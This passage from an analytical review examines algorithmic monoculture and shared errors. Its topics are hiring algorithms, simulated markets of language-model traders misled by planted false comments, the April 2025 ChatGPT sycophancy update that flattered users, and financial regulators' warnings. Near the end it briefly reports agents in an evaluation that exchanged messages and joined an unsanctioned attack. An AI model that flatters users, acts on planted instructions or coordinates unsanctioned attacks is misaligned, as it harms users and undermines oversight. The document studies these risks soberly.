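As in the résumé simulation, applicants who find work do better with a shared algorithm, because every firm makes them an offer and they can choose their favourite. But an applicant at the 80th percentile has a 20% chance of getting no job, and would almost certainly get one if firms assessed people separately. Applicants who can't afford a period without work might therefore prefer separate assessments, though those who care most about a particular firm might prefer the shared algorithm.

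Firms do better with separate assessments, because 25 independent scores will rarely all underrate a strong applicant. As the number of firms grows, they hire almost exclusively the best people, even if each firm's judgement is much less accurate than the shared algorithm. This depends on very large errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan point to a later proof by Peng and Garg that the result reverses if large errors are common enough. With many firms, the highest score then reflects luck, and every applicant has the same chance of being hired whatever their merit.

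A shared algorithm also removes the advantage of applying more widely, whereas in the résumé simulation it only reduced that advantage. People who can submit many applications therefore gain more from separate assessments. These results kept the same direction in simulations where applicants tended to like the same firms. The model doesn't cover algorithms biased against a racial or social group.

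### The objections that have some force

Hedden and Raghavan accept two objections to shared algorithms, both about information. The first, which Peng and Garg demonstrate, is that many independent judges together know more than one judge does. Hedden and Raghavan give three reasons why this isn't decisive.

First, real judges aren't independent. Recruiters share prejudices, such as a preference for attractive people, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Measurements have also found correlated errors between language models. Second, firms have an incentive to find good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks, if they can. Third, a shared algorithm can combine many separate assessments. If 25 independent scores each have a typical error of 0.5, their average has a typical error of 0.1.

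Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 applicants to compare ways of scoring them. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate scores chose the best people, separate scores came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came third. But averaging requires someone to keep producing the separate scores, and firms often buy a shared algorithm to avoid that work. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that such averaging is always practical.

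The second objection is that a shared algorithm may stop trying people or products that had an unlucky start. In another simulation, 1,000 people chose one after another between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, a few early failures could stop people from ever choosing the better option again. When separate groups kept separate records, the combined results identified the better option more often. Hedden and Raghavan prove that this holds generally if enough people choose.

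Hiring reduces the problem because firms can't all employ the same favourite and have to try others. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate assessments still did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. Pooling all the firms' initial information did better than separate assessments at choosing productive workers, and about equally well at identifying the best ones. Hedden and Raghavan add that many online platforms already experiment with less certain options. They consider exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to shared algorithms, but not a decisive one against every kind.

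They also consider whether a single algorithm would encourage applicants to game it, since everyone would have the same target. It might, but an applicant facing many algorithms could also pick one firm and game its system. Averaging several scores would make gaming less effective, because a trick that raises one score usually leaves the others unchanged.

### Trading agents that read the same false news

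In a financial market, every trade changes the price that other traders see, so shared errors can build up. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Traders run by a language model saw recent prices, their own holdings and a rough estimate of the true value, then chose whether to buy or sell. "Noise traders" bought and sold at random. The researchers varied the share of each kind of trader and measured tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value.

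With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of language-model traders rose. The models' similar behaviour helped here because they all bought when the price was too low.

The researchers then gave every trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. Tracking error now rose with the share of language-model traders. In a market made up entirely of language-model traders, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42 to 68% of the language-model traders' orders moved the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

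This shows that a population of identical traders can do worse than random traders if they all accept the same false claim, but their similarity may not have caused all of the damage. Every trader received the same instruction, and anyone who followed it would have aimed for a price of about 92 to 96 when the true value was 120. Noise traders can't read the comments, so the comments couldn't mislead them, and human traders who believed the comments might have done just as badly. Each simulated market also used only one language model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have helped.

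In a separate test, Ross and colleagues compared seven models from four companies in 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how strongly the rest correlated between models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, but pairs from the same company did not differ detectably from other pairs. They conclude that using more suppliers wouldn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

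That conclusion is too strong for the data. At most three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, which is too few to rule out an effect. Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, found that errors on one leaderboard matched more often between models from the same company. The remaining trades include reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, and some of these reactions may be sensible. Capable models may therefore behave alike partly because they interpret the same evidence correctly.

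Real markets can also correct a false price in ways the simulation could not. An investor who ignored the comments could buy the asset cheaply and sell it when the price recovered, and that buying would push the price back up. But investors who have borrowed money may have to sell as prices fall, which can make a crash worse. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such features could increase or reduce the effect. They also cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, so coordinated failure can happen in real markets without language models. However, the fivefold to sevenfold increase describes an artificial market with no other traders to resist the false news.

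### Can one dataset produce independent models?

A developer might try to reduce shared errors by training several models that fail on different people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove when this can work with a single set of training data. For models that make yes-or-no decisions, they analyze the probability that all *k* models get the same person wrong.

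Training each model on its own sample solves the problem. If one model has a probability *q* of being wrong about a person, *k* independently trained models are all wrong with probability $q^k$. However, this takes *k* times as much data.

When models are trained on one shared sample, some errors are unavoidable. Suppose one good applicant in 1,000 has a type of career that the other records give no clue about. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, and every model trained on the sample may then reject such applicants. Training more models on the same people won't help, but increasing the sample to 7,000 reduces the chance of missing the group to about 0.1%. More generally, Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, reducing the chance of a shared error to γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\gamma)$.

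Other errors come from random choices made during training, and a developer can reduce these by training again with different choices. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for methods that are "replicable". For any one person, such a method gives the same decision on two different samples with probability at least 1 − ρ, as long as the random choices are the same. If *q* is below one half, the chance that all *k* models are wrong about that person is then at most

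$$(2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for all but a fraction $\sqrt{\rho}$ of samples. With *q* = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the limit is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%, and it applies to at least 90% of samples.

Consistency across samples helps to produce different models because, if the data hardly affect a decision, the random choices must determine most of the errors. New random choices therefore give the person a new chance. But replicable methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data between models unless a developer needs replicability for other reasons.

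These theorems are about simple classifiers and don't show how to make two language models fail independently. They also leave open what happens when models share pretrained components, as many commercial products do. The lower bound does imply that running several models trained on the same records provides little protection against a gap in those records.

### The conditions for harm

The theory suggests that sameness is dangerous when systems share errors, act at the same time, and have nobody independent to correct them. Shared answers alone aren't enough to cause harm, because the trading agents that followed false news together had also corrected prices together when their information was accurate.

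Timing matters because a firm that chooses second, as in the hiring paradox, knows that the first choice has gone. If both firms make an offer to the same person at once, one may be left with an empty post. Baek, Bastani and Chen, in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), find that firms can do much better by allowing for one another's choices than by following the shared ranking. For example, if two firms each pick at random from the top two names, they clash only half the time. Hedden and Raghavan accept that such clashes could leave jobs unfilled, which would weaken their argument that the number of people hired stays the same.

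A firm with its own recruiter, an investor who bets against a false price, or a person who hears appeals can independently correct a shared algorithm's mistakes. Suppose the algorithm wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, and everyone it wrongly rejects appeals. If reviewers assess the applicants themselves and overturn 80% of the mistakes, wrongful rejections fall to 6% of good applicants. If the reviewers rely on the same algorithm with the same information, the rate stays at 30%.

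## Deployed systems: recorded failures that many users shared

Of the cases here, a flawed ChatGPT update in April 2025 comes closest to a shared failure caused by preference tuning. OpenAI partly blamed training on user feedback, but the update affected only one product, and OpenAI did not publish any measurement of whether answers had become less varied. Financial regulators have warned that firms using similar models could make the same mistakes, though they have little evidence that this has affected markets.

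### What would count as evidence

A shared failure is evidence of harm from low diversity only if separate deployments failed in the same way, and did so because their models behave alike. A breakdown at one supplier doesn't qualify. Suppose the assistants of three banks all fail customers who ask about refunds. There are several possible reasons:

- All three banks rent computing from the same data centre, and it loses power.
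- All three assistants look up the rule on the same outdated web page.
- The assistants run on different companies' models and have the correct page, but they all misread the rule in the same way.

Only the last of these could be a harm from low diversity, and even then the rule might be so badly written that human staff would misread it too.

The case is harder to classify if the banks rent the same model. If that model misreads the rule in 30% of conversations, some customers at each bank will get the right answer, and staff may notice the contradiction. If it misreads the rule in 99%, nearly every customer gets the same wrong answer. The banks share a supplier in both cases, but in the second, low diversity has also helped to spread the error.

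Predictable passwords in generated code meet part of this test because separate projects received the same weakness. However, the security companies that studied them counted weak passwords, not break-ins.

### Errors that commercial services shared

Researchers worried that every algorithm would reject the same person, so they checked services that companies were already selling. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used records from 2020 to 2022 of nine such services, from suppliers including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Three services recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The records covered eleven test datasets.

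The table shows four of them. The last column gives the share of items all three services would get wrong if their errors were independent.

| Dataset | Best service wrong | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (EXPW) | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Texts (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Texts (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

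On every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Joint failures were often about half as common as failures by the best service. In those cases, when the best service failed someone, there was only about an even chance that at least one of the other two would succeed.

Improvements to one service rarely corrected these shared failures. Items that both other services also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service corrected 78 shared failures on the WAIMAI texts and created 78 new ones.

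Difficult items could explain much of this, because a service will usually correct its easier mistakes first. Toups and colleagues found that the services failed together more often on faces when human annotators disagreed about the emotion shown. But they also failed together on some faces that nearly all the annotators labelled the same way. Difficulty alone would explain the overlap only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. That quarter would account for nearly 90% of all errors, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme.

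They also compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but the models' overlap depended on skin tone. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone.

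This is good evidence that products from competing companies failed on the same cases. It is weak evidence about output diversity in today's assistants, because these services chose a label from a short list instead of writing answers. Toups and colleagues couldn't test whether shared training data or components caused the overlap, because the companies disclosed too little about their systems. The items also came from test datasets, so the audit counts errors, not people harmed. Kim and colleagues' later leaderboard study made a similar comparison of language models, but it also used test questions.

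### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers in their ratings, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

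Training on these ratings is a form of preference tuning, and the formula for its optimum shows how a new signal can change a model's usual answer. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the model starts with an even split and β = 0.1, it will give the frank answer 88% of the time when only the main signal counts, but 27% of the time when the two signals are averaged equally. At β = 1, where the model stays more varied, adding the user ratings would lower the frank answer's share only from 55% to 48%.

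Strong concentration could therefore turn a small change in the reward into a change that most users notice. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights of the signals or the variety of the answers before and after the update, so nobody can use it to check whether this happened.

OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had rewarded, so it was a poor independent check on those ratings.

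OpenAI discovered the problem by monitoring early use and user feedback for two days after the release. Late on April 27, it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This figure counts all users, not just those who received a harmful answer. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the update reached only ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in a blog post about that account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that ChatGPT used its own custom version of GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say that companies renting GPT-4o for their own software received the same change.

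The update therefore doesn't pass the test, because one company served one faulty model through one product. Sycophancy also doesn't require low diversity, since a model can flatter each person differently. But the update does show that a fault in preference tuning can reach a very large number of people within days. In its first statement, OpenAI made the related point that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people.

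### When a shared service stops working

ChatGPT kept answering throughout the sycophancy episode. In an outage, users get no answers, so output diversity makes no difference.

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in a 2024 working paper that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, cites the result in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The result is evidence that many investors depend on the same service, but not that they receive the same bad advice from it.

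The most disruptive recent example of a shared failure came in July 2024, when a flawed software update from the security company CrowdStrike caused IT failures worldwide and interrupted some banking and payment services. No language model was involved, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) uses the incident to illustrate what could happen if many firms relied on a few AI models to serve customers. An outage of those models could then stop urgent payments.

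A second supplier protects against outages even if its model gives the same answers. If two suppliers are each independently unavailable 1% of the time, both will be unavailable at once only 0.01% of the time. But if their models both get the same 5% of cases wrong, a firm that switches between them will still get that 5% wrong.

### What financial regulators have said

Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which brings together public officials and private firms, also made this distinction at a workshop in October 2025. They listed dependence on a few suppliers as one risk and similar models as another. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record the concern that similar models could produce correlated errors "even across different vendors". This was the view of the workshop's members, not a finding by the Bank.

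In April 2025, the Bank of England described two ways this could happen. If many lenders relied on the same model components or data, a hidden flaw could lead them all to misjudge the same risks and misprice loans. The Bank compared this with the 2008 financial crisis, when collective mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble. Trading firms with similar models might also buy the same assets and then all sell at once in a crisis.

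In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board gave a similar warning, listing "model uniformity" among the features of AI that could make systemic risks worse (ESRB 2025). None of these warnings includes an example of a loss that similar models have already caused.

The FSB said in October 2025 that there was still "little empirical evidence" that correlations driven by AI affect market outcomes. This is weak reassurance, because the lack of evidence may partly reflect how few authorities are looking. The FSB's survey of its members received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on the use of AI, but only a few collected any on correlated behaviour. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

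FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published in June, again names market correlations as one of four main weaknesses that AI could create. But it reports little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading, which would be one of the most direct ways for many firms to make the same trading error. In July, the Bank of England stressed a different danger, that advanced models could help attackers exploit software flaws, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

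In its *Response to Consultation*, the campaign group Better Markets argues that the danger of correlated AI behaviour is already real, and criticises the FSB for treating such behaviour mainly as a by-product of shared suppliers. The group cites a crash in cryptocurrency prices in October 2025, when simultaneous selling by algorithms led to about $19.3 billion in forced sales and wiped out some 1.6 million accounts.

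Better Markets gives no evidence that the trading programs involved in the crash used language models or resembled one another. Forced sales by traders who have borrowed too much can spread even when their programs differ. To count the crash as harm from similar models, investigators would need to know which programs sold first and why.

### What incident reports would have to record

None of these cases traces the same failure in separate deployments to preference tuning. OpenAI's account does link preference tuning to a failure that many users shared, but only tentatively and within one product. Willison compared that account to a good report on an outage, yet even such a detailed account lacks the measurements that would show whether low diversity played a part. To settle the question, an incident report would need to include:

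- the exact model and version that each organisation used, with its settings and hidden instructions
- the requests that failed, the answers, and any outside data the systems had looked up
- the results of repeating those requests many times, on the same model and on other companies' models
- the results from copies of the model saved before and after each training stage
- the performance of people, or of unrelated systems, on the same cases

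Suppose twelve lenders, using models from three companies, all overvalue flats with short leases. Investigators repeat each valuation 100 times and find that every model overvalues the flats in about 95 attempts, so random sampling doesn't explain the error. If copies saved just before preference tuning made the error in only 40 attempts, the tuning made it much more common. If those copies already made it in 95, the cause lies in earlier training or in the flats themselves. If experienced human valuers make the same mistake, the flats may be hard to value.

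Outsiders can repeat the requests, but usually only the developer has the saved copies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log incidents of AI misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators, preferably independent of the company, to trace the behaviour to the conditions of training and use.

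Reports also need to record any communication between the systems. About 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an unsanctioned attack in July 2026. They had exchanged messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so their behaviour isn't evidence that systems fail in the same way without communicating.

Financial authorities have begun to consider what data to collect. The Bank of England lists reports of AI incidents as a possible future source of information. The Financial Stability Board suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model, its features or its training data. A count of models alone would reveal shared suppliers, but two banks with different suppliers would look independent even if their models made the same mistakes.
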